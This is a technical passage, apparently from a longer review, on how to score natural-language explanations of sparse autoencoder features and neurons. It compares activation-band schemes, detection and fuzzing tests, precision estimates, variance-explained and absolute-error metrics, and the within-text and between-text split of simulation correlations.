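| 2nd | 0.98–1.96 | 2,350 | 0.11–0.22 | 1,000 |
| 3rd | 1.96–2.94 | 880 | 0.22–0.36 | 1,000 |
| 5th | 3.9–4.9 | 120 | 0.51–0.69 | 1,000 |
| 8th | 6.9–7.8 | 7 | 1.2–1.6 | 1,000 |
| Highest | 8.8–9.8 | 1 or 2 | 2.3–9.8 | 1,000 |

The upper five equal-width bands hold about 75 firings, less than 1% of the total. If an evaluator scores each band and averages the ten results, the strongest tenth of firings gets 75% of the weight and the weaker half gets 8%. In the Pearson correlation, the strongest tenth gets 60% and the weaker half 3%, so averaging over equal-width bands favors the peaks even more than the correlation's squaring does. Averaging over equal-number bands gives the strongest tenth 10% and the weaker half 50%. The measured share of firings that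 match the peak-only explanation would be 75% with the equal-width average and 10% with the equal-number average.

Equal-width bands also depend on a single value, the strongest activation. With only 100 firings, the strongest would be about 5.2 and the lowest band would hold 40% of them instead of 62%. With a million firings, the strongest would be about 14.4 and the lowest band would hold 76%. The lowest band would therefore cover a different range of activations for two evaluators who use different amounts of text.

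But the highest equal-number band runs from 2.3 to 9.8, three quarters of the whole range, and could easily hide a change of meaning at 5. Equal-width bands, or further divisions of the top tenth, are better for finding the activation level at which an explanation starts to hold, for instance to set an alarm.

### How well people can interpret each band

Anthropic divided the activations of each feature or neuron into eleven bands of equal width, because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one if people look only at the strongest examples. A blinded rater, one of the paper's authors, rated 412 bands from 162 features and neurons of the one-layer model.

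The rater first formed an interpretation from examples in all the bands and from the tokens that the unit makes more likely to come next. The rubric then awarded up to 14 points, including up to five for how well the strongly activating tokens in the examples fit the interpretation. The other points were for the rater's confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and how well the unit's effect on the next token matched the interpretation.

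The median feature band scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Feature bands with stronger activations fit the interpretation better. The median of 12 counts every band equally, however many firings it holds. If the example feature had eleven equal-width bands, the lowest would hold about 59% of its firings and the highest only one or two firings, but both would count the same. The scores also cover less than a quarter of the bands that 162 units have, and they rest on one person's judgment.

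A later experiment, in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), used more raters, most of them language models, and divided activations by strength into ten bands with equal numbers of activations. Each rater saw five short texts. The feature fired on four of them, all from the same band, and did not fire on the fifth. The rater had to pick out the fifth, which a random guess would do 20% of the time. The rater needs no explanation of the feature, so the task tests whether the activations in a band visibly have something in common.

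On 105 features from SAEs for a small open model, people were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest activations, but still well above chance. For the features that were easiest to interpret overall, it stayed above 75% in the weakest tenths. This is evidence against dismissing weak activations as noise, at least for the more interpretable features.

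Paulo and Belrose then used five texts on which the feature fired, four from the same tenth and one from a different tenth. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. If most features had a single meaning and were simply on or off, the result should have been close to chance, which is 20%. When most of the texts came from a weak band, the model never did better than chance, and it found a single strong text among weak ones only 13% of the time. Perhaps the weak firings are so varied that a strong one doesn't stand out among them.

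### Detection and fuzzing step by step

Scoring an explanation in every band requires many more texts than simulation can handle at a reasonable price. Detection and fuzzing make this affordable because the scorer gives one yes-or-no answer per text instead of a prediction for every token.

In detection, the evaluator collects 32-token texts, some where the feature fires and some where it doesn't, and shuffles them. A language model receives the explanation and five texts at a time, without any activations, and returns a one or a zero for each text to indicate whether it has the feature. An answer is correct if it matches whether the feature fired anywhere in the text. Because the evaluator knows which tenth each firing text came from, they can calculate accuracy for each tenth. EleutherAI's first version used five firing texts from each tenth and twenty texts where the feature didn't fire.

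Fuzzing marks some of the tokens in a text, and the model judges whether the marks are right. EleutherAI took seven texts from each tenth. In five of them it marked the tokens on which the feature fired, and in the other two it marked the same average number of tokens on which the feature did not fire. The model should accept a text only if every marked token fits the explanation. In an example from Paulo and colleagues' prompt, the explanation is about positions in American football. A text with marks on "defensive" and "to the" is marked incorrectly, because "to the" is not a position.

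The two tests can give the same explanation very different scores. One feature of Gemma 2 9B fires on linking verbs in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its explanation, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. The explanation helps locate the tokens where the feature fires, but nearly every text contains such a verb, so it doesn't help distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

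Fuzzing can also be too easy, because the marks show the scorer which tokens to consider. Another explanation, which describes web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to work out for itself which parts of the address activate the feature. Chen found that a rule that only counts the marked tokens can judge Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing items more accurately than language models that read the explanation. EleutherAI had the opposite problem in its early tests, where its scorer mostly failed to notice wrong marks even though they were on randomly chosen tokens.

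### Explanations from the strongest texts and from all tenths

Paulo and colleagues used these tests to find out how the choice of examples shown to the explainer affects its explanations. They took more than 500 features from the 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations from the texts that activated each feature most strongly, from a random sample of the texts that activated it, or from texts spread across the activation bands. They then scored each explanation on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth, and 100 that did not.

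| Examples given to the explainer | Median fuzzing accuracy | Median detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest texts | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random firing texts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Spread over the bands | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (another feature's explanation or similar random text) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The overall differences are small. A score that takes less compute, which uses a small model to measure how similar each text is to the explanation, was even higher for the strongest texts (0.70) than for texts spread over the bands (0.68).

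The scores for each band show a difference that these medians don't. Explanations written from the strongest texts were better at rejecting silent texts but missed more firings outside the top band, most of all in the weakest tenths. The other explanations also did worse on weak firings, but their accuracy fell less. As Paulo and colleagues point out, this difference would not have appeared if the test had used only the strongest texts.

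For one feature, the texts that activated it most strongly led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Texts from across the activation distribution led to an explanation that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrower explanation is neater, but it describes less accurately when the feature fires. It scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broader one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

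Another feature showed the opposite result. The explanation based on the strongest texts was about food, often leftovers, and scored 0.89 on both tests. The one based on the wider selection vaguely described words near prepositions, articles and expressions of quantity, and scored 0.57 and 0.54. A mixture of strong and weak examples can evidently confuse an explainer, so broader examples don't always give a better explanation of the weak firings.

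Part of the average advantage of wider examples may also come from how the test works. EleutherAI, which had found a similar advantage on GPT-2, says that an explainer should do better when its examples come from the same distribution as the test. By the same reasoning, a test on the strongest texts would favor an explainer that saw the strongest texts. The choice between the two kinds of examples therefore depends on which firings the explanation is supposed to cover.

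Some later work has not followed Paulo and colleagues' example. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* still gives the explainer the ten strongest sentences. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scores explanations on up to 64 texts where the feature fires, all from the stronger half of activations, and 64 where it doesn't. On such a sample, an explanation of the example feature would get a perfect score even if it missed the weaker half of firings.

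Even ten texts per tenth give only a rough estimate for a single feature. If an explanation lets the scorer recognise half of the firings in some band, the evaluator could easily get anywhere from two to eight right answers out of ten. Averages over 500 features are much steadier. To measure each band of one feature to within about ten percentage points, an evaluator would need about 100 firings per band, or 1,000 in all. The example feature fires often enough for this, but many features of the Gemma SAE fired fewer than 200 times in ten million tokens.

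### Agreement with people, and cost

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 explanations on a total of 700 texts. The four possible ratings ranged from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activating tokens. They then computed the rank correlation between each scoring method's scores and the average human ratings.

| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost for 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost for 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
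|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 0.60 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | not given | $18,700 | $219,100 |

At 100 texts per feature, fuzzing and detection are at least five times cheaper than the fast version of simulation, and the slower version costs about 30 times as much as fuzzing. The slower version works with any model, but the fast one needs the model's probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

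With 81 explanations, each correlation is uncertain by 0.1 or more, so detection and simulation are effectively tied and fuzzing is probably somewhat ahead. Paulo and Belrose later found a wider gap between fuzzing and detection using a different human test. Across their 105 features, people's accuracy at identifying the text that did not activate the feature had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.48 with detection scores.

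Neither comparison provides much evidence about whether explanations are too broad. The people in the first study judged how well an explanation fit the text they were shown, and "the word stop" fits every text in which a feature fires on "don't stop". To notice that this explanation is too broad, they would have needed to see "stop" in texts where the feature did not fire.

### The example feature and the silent text

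With 100 firing texts and 100 silent ones, plain accuracy is the average of the share of firing texts that the scorer accepts and the share of silent texts that it rejects. This average is called balanced accuracy, and evaluators can also use it when the two groups differ in size, as EleutherAI did with its 50 firing and 20 silent texts.

We assume an ideal scorer that follows each of the three explanations exactly. In fuzzing with one marked token per text, the scorer judges single tokens. With the peak-only explanation, it accepts a tenth of the firings and rejects every silent token, which gives a score of $(0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55$. The complete explanation scores 1. With the too-broad explanation, the scorer accepts every firing and nine silent tokens per firing. Ordinary text has 999 silent tokens per firing, so the scorer still rejects 99.1% of them, and the explanation scores 0.995.

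| Explanation | Firings accepted, weaker nine tenths | Firings accepted, strongest tenth | Balanced accuracy, fuzzing | Balanced accuracy, detection | Precision in ordinary text | F1 in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-only | 0% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Too-broad | 100% | 100% | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The band scores show the flaw in the peak-only explanation, which none of the correlations on a top-and-random sample did. They do not distinguish the too-broad explanation from the complete one, because the two have identical profiles.

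F1 is a common way to combine precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is close to the lower of precision and recall when they differ greatly. In ordinary text, the peak-only explanation has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and the too-broad one has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so both get an F1 of 0.18. F1 gives this result only if firings are as rare in the sample as in ordinary text. On 100 firing tokens and 100 random silent ones, the too-broad explanation would wrongly accept about one silent token, and its F1 would be 0.995 again. Changing the metric therefore doesn't help unless the evaluator also corrects for the mix of texts.

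Detection does better because each silent text contains 32 tokens, any of which the explanation could wrongly cover. If the nine extra tokens per firing are spread evenly over ordinary text, about 25% of silent texts contain at least one, which lowers the balanced accuracy of the too-broad explanation to 0.87. The penalty shrinks as features get rarer. If a feature fires on 1 token in 10,000 and the explanation still covers nine silent tokens per firing, only 3% of silent texts contain one, and balanced accuracy rises to 0.99.

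### Estimating precision in ordinary text

An evaluator can often estimate precision from results that are already available. Let $p$ be the share of ordinary texts in which the feature fires, $R$ the share of those that the scorer accepts, and $q$ the share of silent texts that it wrongly accepts. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)\,q}.$$

The example feature fires in about 3.1% of 32-token texts. For the too-broad explanation, $R = 1$ and $q = 0.25$, so precision is about 0.11. With 100 silent texts, the evaluator would see about 25 mistakes, which is enough for a reasonable estimate, so the test that Paulo and colleagues ran would already supply the missing figure for this feature.

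A sample of 100 silent texts would be too small for much rarer features. If a feature fires 200 times in ten million tokens, or on 1 token in 50,000, an explanation that covers nine silent tokens per firing applies to about 0.6% of silent texts. More than half of all samples of 100 silent texts would then contain no mistakes, and the explanation would look perfect although its precision is about 0.1. To see 25 mistakes, the evaluator would need about 4,300 silent texts. At Paulo and colleagues' prices for detection with Llama, these would cost about 25 cents per feature, compared with 0.6 cents for 100 texts.

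Real scorers also make mistakes. If a model wrongly accepts 10% of silent texts whatever the explanation, even the complete explanation of the example feature has a measured precision of only 0.25. For the feature that fires on 1 token in 50,000, it falls below 0.01. Low precision in ordinary text may therefore reflect the scorer's mistakes more than flaws in the explanation. Running the same scorer on the same silent texts with an unrelated explanation gives a rough estimate of how many of the mistakes come from the scorer.

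### Harder silent texts

An evaluator can look for texts where the feature is inactive and the explanation is likely to be wrong, instead of reading thousands of random texts. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the need for such texts. Most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of the data.

EleutherAI took its counterexamples from similar features by using the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the closest vectors. Balanced accuracy in detection fell from over 80% to about chance, though some of the drop may come from texts that activated both features. Accuracy recovered as EleutherAI used more distant features.

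*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) builds a separate score from the same idea. For each feature, it finds the features that overlap with it most, measured as the number of places where both fire divided by the number where at least one does. A judge then rates how well the feature's explanation fits each text in a pair, one for the feature and one for one of the overlapping features. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher rating. An explanation such as "the word stop" would score poorly if another feature covered "stop" in road signs.

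The paper also proposes a correction that needs no new judgments. It divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. This is crude because two features with the same largely accurate description would each lose half their score, no matter how similar the features are.

Comparing features shows that an explanation is too broad only when another feature covers the extra text. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* instead looks for counterexamples among sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble the relevant ones. It does this because it finds that explanations tend to be too broad and that similar sentences are better at proving them wrong.

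Harder texts lower a score more when the evaluator includes more of them. If half of the silent tokens in a fuzzing test are random and the other half are ones that the too-broad explanation wrongly covers, the explanation's balanced accuracy falls from 0.995 to 0.75. If all of them are wrongly covered, it falls to 0.5. Neither number measures how often the explanation is wrong in ordinary text, where it wrongly covers less than 1% of silent tokens. Hard texts are good for comparing two explanations of the same feature, but scores for different features are comparable only if their texts are equally hard.

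Precision is easiest to measure when a program can apply the explanation. Gao and colleagues used a tool called Neuron to Graph, which describes a feature as a set of short word sequences, some with gaps that any word can fill. A program can search any amount of text for these sequences and count how often the feature fires on them, so precision, recall and F1 can be calculated without a language model as the scorer. But these patterns can express far less than English can, and Gao and colleagues would like a practical way to estimate precision for ordinary English explanations too.

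A search can also help with some English explanations. For "the word stop", a program can find every "stop" in ten million tokens, and the evaluator can look up the recorded activations for a random 100 of them. If the feature fires on ten, precision is about 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03, however rare the feature is. For "references to world records", the search would have to be broader, perhaps finding every text with "record", "fastest" or "Guinness", and a language model would then pick out the texts that fit. The estimate would omit references that use none of these words, but the scorer would read a few hundred texts instead of several thousand.

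## Using variance explained and other error measures

The Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so an alternative is to measure how far each prediction is from the true activation. Variance explained does this with squared errors, which give strong activations as much weight as the correlation does. It also penalizes predictions of the wrong scale, so it can rank a different explanation first. Measures based on absolute errors or on transformed activations give weak activations more weight.

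### The link with the squared correlation

Variance explained is one minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the true activations:

$$V = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}.$$

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect simulator and 0 for one that always predicts the average activation, and it has no lower limit. For a rare feature, the average is almost zero, so a simulator that never predicts that the feature fires also scores about 0.

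Suppose the evaluator first rescales the predictions by the best straight line, replacing each $\hat{a}_i$ with $\alpha + \beta\hat{a}_i$. The best $\alpha$ makes the average error zero, which leaves a squared error of

$$\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2 - 2\beta\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}}) + \beta^2\sum_i(\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})^2 .$$

This is smallest when $\beta$ equals the sum in the middle term divided by the sum in the last term. Substituting that value and dividing by the variance term gives an error of $1 - r^2$, so $V = r^2$.

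After rescaling, the peak-only explanation of the example feature explains 55% of the variance, the complete one 50% and the too-broad one 5%. The ranking is the same as with correlation because the strongest tenth of firings still contributes 60% of the sum of squares.

Squaring correlations makes scores look lower. OpenAI's mark of 0.8 becomes 64% of the variance, and the average of about 0.12 that Lee and colleagues found for neurons becomes 1.4%. Squaring can also change comparisons between groups of features. Two features with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average correlation as two features at 0.5, but their average variance explained is 41% instead of 25%. A negative correlation becomes a positive score unless the evaluator requires the fitted line to slope upwards.

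### The penalty for wrong sizes

Without rescaling, variance explained depends on the exact values the simulator predicts. The table shows this for a simulator that predicts the same value wherever the explanation applies and zero elsewhere.

| Predicted value | Peak-only | Complete | Too-broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −4 |
| 3 | 0.54 | −1.5 | −42 |
| 6 | 0.18 | −12 | −174 |
| Best straight line | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

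The correlations are 0.74, 0.71 and 0.22 in every row. Variance explained is positive only if the predicted value is less than twice the average true activation on the tokens covered. That limit is 6.6 for the peak-only explanation, 2 for the complete one and 0.2 for the too-broad one. The complete explanation therefore scores well above the peak-only one if the simulator predicts 1, but far below it if the simulator predicts 3.

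A little algebra separates the penalty from the correlation. If $u$ is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true activations, and $b$ is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the true activations, then

$$V = r^2 - (r-u)^2 - b^2 .$$

For the complete explanation with predictions of 3, $u$ is about 2.12, so the middle term is 2 and $V$ is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$. The last term is negligible here, but it can become very large if the simulator's predictions are all off by the same amount. Adding 1 to every prediction would lower $V$ by about 500, because the example feature's variance is only about 0.002.

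This penalty is fair if the predictions will be put back into the model, where their sizes matter. But explanations rarely include sizes, and the usual scale from 0 to 10 makes a good guess unlikely. If the example feature's strongest activation is 12, its average activation when it fires is only 0.8 on that scale. A simulator that guesses a middling 5 is predicting an activation of 6, which gives the complete explanation a score of −12. This is unfair as a test of the description, because adding just the feature's average activation when it fires would raise the score to 0.50.

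The evaluator can supply that number by fitting the straight line on separate text, and doesn't need much of it. If the predicted value is the average of 100 firings, sampling error lowers the complete explanation's score by about 0.005 on average. With five firings, it lowers the score by about 0.1. The kind of text matters more than the amount. If the line is fitted on a top-and-random sample whose only firings are five peaks of 6, the complete explanation's predicted value becomes 6 and its score on ordinary text is again −12, while the peak-only explanation would still score 0.18.

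### What OpenAI's code does

OpenAI released its scoring code together with its explanations. In that code, the record of a scored simulation has a field for the correlation and optional fields for two error measures, $R^2$ (variance explained) and an absolute-deviation score. The function that returns the preferred score returns the correlation.

According to comments in the code, the simulator's 0 to 10 scale is arbitrary and shouldn't be read as a neuron's activation. Errors measured on that scale would mean little, so the predictions need calibration first. OpenAI calibrates them by fitting a straight line. Chen points out that this leaves the correlation unchanged whenever the fitted slope is positive. However, it can completely change the other two scores.

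### Absolute errors

The code defines the absolute-deviation score as

$$A = 1 - \frac{\sum_i |a_i - \hat{a}_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

A missed firing now adds its activation to the error instead of the square of its activation, so the strongest tenth of the example feature's firings gets 33% of the weight instead of 60%. A simulator that is exact on the strongest tenth and predicts zero elsewhere gets $A = 0.33$, although its correlation is 0.77.

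Under absolute error, the best constant prediction for an on/off explanation is the median activation on the tokens it covers, not the mean. The complete explanation then scores 0.31 and the peak-only one 0.26, which reverses their order under variance explained, but again by a small margin. The too-broad explanation scores 0 at best. The feature is silent on nine in ten of the tokens this explanation covers, so the median is zero and the best prediction is the same as it would be without the explanation. In general, an on/off explanation can score above 0 under absolute error only if the feature fires on more than half of the tokens the explanation covers. That seems too harsh for an explanation with a precision of 0.4, such as "the word stop", which still greatly narrows the search for firings.

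Absolute error is also a poor fit for the usual simulator, which predicts the average of its probability distribution. If the simulator puts 60% of its probability on 0 and 40% on 6, it predicts 2.4, but the median, 0, would minimize the expected absolute error. OpenAI's code keeps the simulator's most likely values and their probabilities, so an evaluator could compute the median instead.

Small predictions on silent tokens cause more trouble under absolute error. If a simulator predicts 0.01 on average where the example feature is silent, the 999 silent tokens per firing add about 10 to the total error, which is divided by only 1 to get the score. The complete explanation's score falls from 0.31 to about −9.7. Variance explained falls by only 0.05 if each of those predictions is exactly 0.01. An evaluator who uses absolute error therefore has to set small predictions to zero, and loses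 weak firings as under rank correlation.

### Transformed activations

Shrinking the large activations before squaring the errors also reduces the weight of the peaks. The function $\ln(1+a)$ maps 0 to 0, 1 to 0.69, and 10 to 2.4. Applying it to the true activations and then fitting the best straight line as before gives the second row below. The third row uses the square root instead.

| Measure | Weight of strongest tenth | Weight of weaker half | Peak-only | Complete | Too-broad |
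|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 60% | 3% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Same, after $\ln(1+a)$ | 40% | 8% | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Same, after $\sqrt{a}$ | 33% | 15% | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Absolute error | 33% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0 |

All of these are calculations for the example feature. Nobody seems to have tested the transformed scores on real explanations.

Both transformations put the complete explanation well ahead, partly because they reduce the spread among the firings that an on/off prediction can't capture. The logarithm's weighting depends awkwardly on the units. Below 1, $\ln(1+a)$ is close to $a$, so weak activations still count roughly by their squares. If we measured the same feature in units ten times smaller, so that its average firing was 10, the strongest tenth of firings would hold 25% of the weight and the weaker half 20%. Features from different SAEs have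 different scales, so an evaluator would have to divide each feature's activations by its average firing before comparing features. The square root avoids this problem because a change of units multiplies every transformed value by the same number. The squares of the transformed values are the original activations, so the square root weights firings exactly as absolute error does, but without penalizing low precision as heavily.

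A simulator's predictions would need the same transformation if they take a range of values. This can change the correlation as well as the error, because neither transformation is linear.

### Errors in each band

Computing variance explained separately in each tenth of the firings works poorly for explanations that don't give strengths. The second-weakest tenth of the example feature's firings runs only from 0.11 to 0.22, so its variance is tiny. The complete explanation with predictions of 1 would score about −600 there and −5.3 in the strongest tenth. Even the best constant prediction for a tenth scores 0, whether the explanation is good or bad.

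However, squared errors can be added up across groups of tokens, so an evaluator can see which groups the error comes from. With predictions of 1, the complete explanation leaves half of the variance unexplained. The strongest tenth of firings accounts for 63% of that error and the weaker half for 26%, because the description doesn't specify how strong the strong firings are. For the peak-only explanation with predictions of 3.3, 89% of the error comes from firings it doesn't cover. For the too-broad explanation with predictions of 1, 90% comes from silent tokens. The three low scores have different causes, which the correlation alone would not reveal. No published experiment seems to have tried this breakdown.

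### Putting simulated activations back into the model

All of these measures assign weights by a formula chosen in advance. Running the model on the simulated activations would instead let their effect on its output determine the weights. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for the OpenAI team's version of this test:

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{simulated})}{D(\text{average})} .$$

$D(\text{simulated})$ is the difference between the model's original output and its output with simulated activations in place of a neuron's true ones. $D(\text{average})$ is the same difference with the neuron fixed at its average activation. Both use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over tokens and texts. The score is 1 if the simulation leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it changes the output as much as using the average does.

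For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change. If the output were equally sensitive to the feature on every token, the score would be close to unscaled variance explained, with the same emphasis on peaks and the same penalty for predicting activations of the wrong size. In a real model the sensitivity varies, so a weak activation can affect the score more than its square would imply. The divergence also has an upper limit, which caps how much a very strong activation can contribute.

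Anthropic proposed a version for a whole SAE in 2023. It had already replaced the neuron activations of its one-layer model with the SAE's reconstruction, which preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. (An SAE with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.) In principle, researchers could also replace the feature activations with simulated ones and measure how much of the improvement remains. Any further drop below 79% would be due to the explanations rather than the SAE.

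Simulating many features is expensive, since a simple version needs one prediction per feature per token. Anthropic estimated that simulating 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. A sample of 100,000 tokens, enough for about 100 firings of the example feature, would have cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Anthropic also suggested testing single features by measuring how much of a feature's own contribution to the model's predictions the simulation recovers, but saw significant conceptual problems in defining that contribution.

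*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) made this kind of substitution in a model from the open Pythia family, using a transcoder, which is related to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. With all 32,768 transcoder features simulated, the model predicted text only as well as it had 10–15% of the way through training. Setting the layer's output to zero gave a similar result, so a simulator that ignored the explanations and always predicted zero activation would have done only slightly worse.

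That result already includes a correction called quantile normalization, which adjusts the sizes of the predicted activations so that they have the same distribution as the real ones. Without it, the model did about as well as one that had barely been trained. False activations probably explain much of this, because a simulator that wrongly predicts activity for 1% of inactive features adds more than 300 of them at every token. Quantile normalization sets most of these to zero.

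But other corrections can give a lower squared error than matching the distribution. Matching makes the predictions as spread out as the true activations, with $u = 1$ and $b = 0$, so variance explained becomes $2r - 1$, which is negative for any correlation below 0.5. A simulator that finds every firing of the example feature but assigns the strengths at random has $r = 0.5$ and explains none of the variance, while one that predicts the average strength for every firing explains half. Smaller predictions might therefore have done less damage to the model, although squared error is only a rough guide to the loss.

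*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, a newer method that explains a whole activation vector in text instead of simulating features one by one. The autoencoders train on how accurately the vector can be rebuilt from that text, and their score is the fraction of variance explained. Researchers have tested them on three of Anthropic's Claude models. For whole vectors, some tools base this fraction on total squared error divided by total variance, while others take the ratio on each token and then average, which gives more weight to tokens close to the mean. Scores computed in different ways are not comparable. Although training rewards better reconstruction, it does not reduce the rate at which the explanations make false claims about the input text.

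## Checking what a high score rests on

A published simulation score is usually a single correlation, so readers can't rescore the explanation with another metric. OpenAI's scores are an exception. Its files include the true and simulated activations of every scored token, so anyone can divide those correlations into parts without running a simulator. For most other scores, a reader needs new text to measure the explanation's precision and recall or to see whether a new sample gives a similar score.

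### Credit for telling texts apart

A simulator can raise its correlation by predicting more activation in the texts where a feature is more active, or by finding the right tokens within each text. Chen gives an exact formula that separates the two contributions:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\;r_w + \eta\hat{\eta}\;r_b .$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the between-text share of the variance in the true activations, meaning the share that would remain if every token had its text's average activation, and $\hat{\eta}^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation $r_b$ compares the texts' average activations with their average predictions, with longer texts counting for more. The correlation $r_w$ compares how far each token's true and predicted values lie above or below their averages for its text.

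The second term can't be larger than $\eta$, the score a simulator would get by predicting each text's true average activation on every token.

Suppose a feature fires at 8 on the last word of "broke the world record" and not at all in "bought an old record". The average activations of the two texts are 2 and 0. The between-text sum of squares is 8 and the total is 56, so $\eta^2 = 1/7$ and $\eta \approx 0.38$.

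| Explanation | Predictions, first text | Predictions, second text | Within texts | Between texts | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| "Text about achievements" | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| "Achievements, especially the word 'record'" | 2, 2, 2, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| "The word 'record'" | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

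In the third row, the predictions average 3 in the first text and 0 in the second, and 60% of their variance lies between texts, so $\hat{\eta} \approx 0.77$. Both $r_w$ and $r_b$ are 1. The two terms are therefore $0.93 \times 0.63 \approx 0.59$ and $0.38 \times 0.77 \approx 0.29$.

The explanation that names only the topic gets all its credit for differences between texts, while the one that names only the word gets all its credit for differences within them. Both have some value. Chen points out that credit between texts can be legitimate, since an explanation that correctly names the topic of the most active texts should get some. But a reader can't tell from a pooled score of 0.38 whether the simulator identified even one place where the feature fired.

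For the example feature, differences between texts can add very little to the score. In the ten-text sample with five peaks of 6, each peak is one token among 64, and $\eta$ is only 0.09. The peak-only explanation scores 1.00 on that sample, and 0.99 of this comes from within texts. A large within-text share therefore doesn't show that an explanation covers the weak firings.

### What the split shows for neurons and for SAE features

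Neurons are active on many more tokens, so differences between texts matter more. Chen calculated how well two simple rules would score on OpenAI's data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons.

| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Each text's true average activation, on all its tokens | 0.288 |
| 1 on every token of the five top texts, 0 elsewhere | 0.227 |
| GPT-4's simulator, using the explanation | 0.160 |

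The rule in the second row needs only the order of the texts in the file, because OpenAI lists the five top texts first. It scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which had no access to the order of the texts or to their average activations, but it shows how much correlation a simulator can achieve without distinguishing between tokens within a text. A pooled score of 0.160 is well below that level.

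GPT-4 still did better than guessing within texts, with an average $r_w$ of 0.143. If we multiply Chen's averages together, about 0.13 of GPT-4's score comes from within texts and about 0.02 from between them. This is approximate, because the average of a product can differ from the product of averages, but most of the score probably came from individual tokens.

The split also helps compare simulators. Jev, the commercial model that Chen tested against GPT-4, had a pooled correlation 0.037 higher on the same neurons. Differences between texts accounted for 0.027 of that lead and differences within texts for 0.010, so Jev's advantage was mostly in recognising which texts activated a neuron.

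Chen then scored Jev on newly cut texts for 49 features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. For each feature, he took five 64-token texts around places where it fired, with the strongest activation at a random position, and five random texts. Jev's average correlation was 0.331, of which 0.285 came from variation within texts and 0.045 from variation between them. Predictions based only on each text's true average activation would have scored 0.166. Jev beat that on 34 of the 49 features, but the difference isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

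Repeating this requires computing the activations with the beginning-of-text marker included. Chen's activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's on the same excerpts when he included the marker, but only 0.08 when he left it out.

### Scores that need no explanation

Within-text credit can come from how the excerpts were cut. Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for this SAE are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of those where the feature fires, the strongest activation is on the ninth token, which is the middle one. A rule that ignores the explanations and predicts 1 on the middle token and 0 elsewhere has an average correlation of 0.73 over 500 features. Jev, which read the explanations, scored only 0.48 on the stored excerpts of its 49 features. On the newly cut texts, the middle-token rule scored 0.003.

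A simple control is to give the simulator an explanation of a different feature. On the new texts, this lowered Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019. Chen treats a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule that ignores the explanation and the score with a swapped explanation doesn't beat that rule. The swap alone isn't enough, because a simulator can use an explanation and still do worse than a rule about token positions.

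Text length also matters. Chen cut the same firings into texts of 17 and 64 tokens, with the peak activation either in the middle or at a random position. Jev scored 0.084 higher on the short texts, while putting the peak in the middle made almost no difference.

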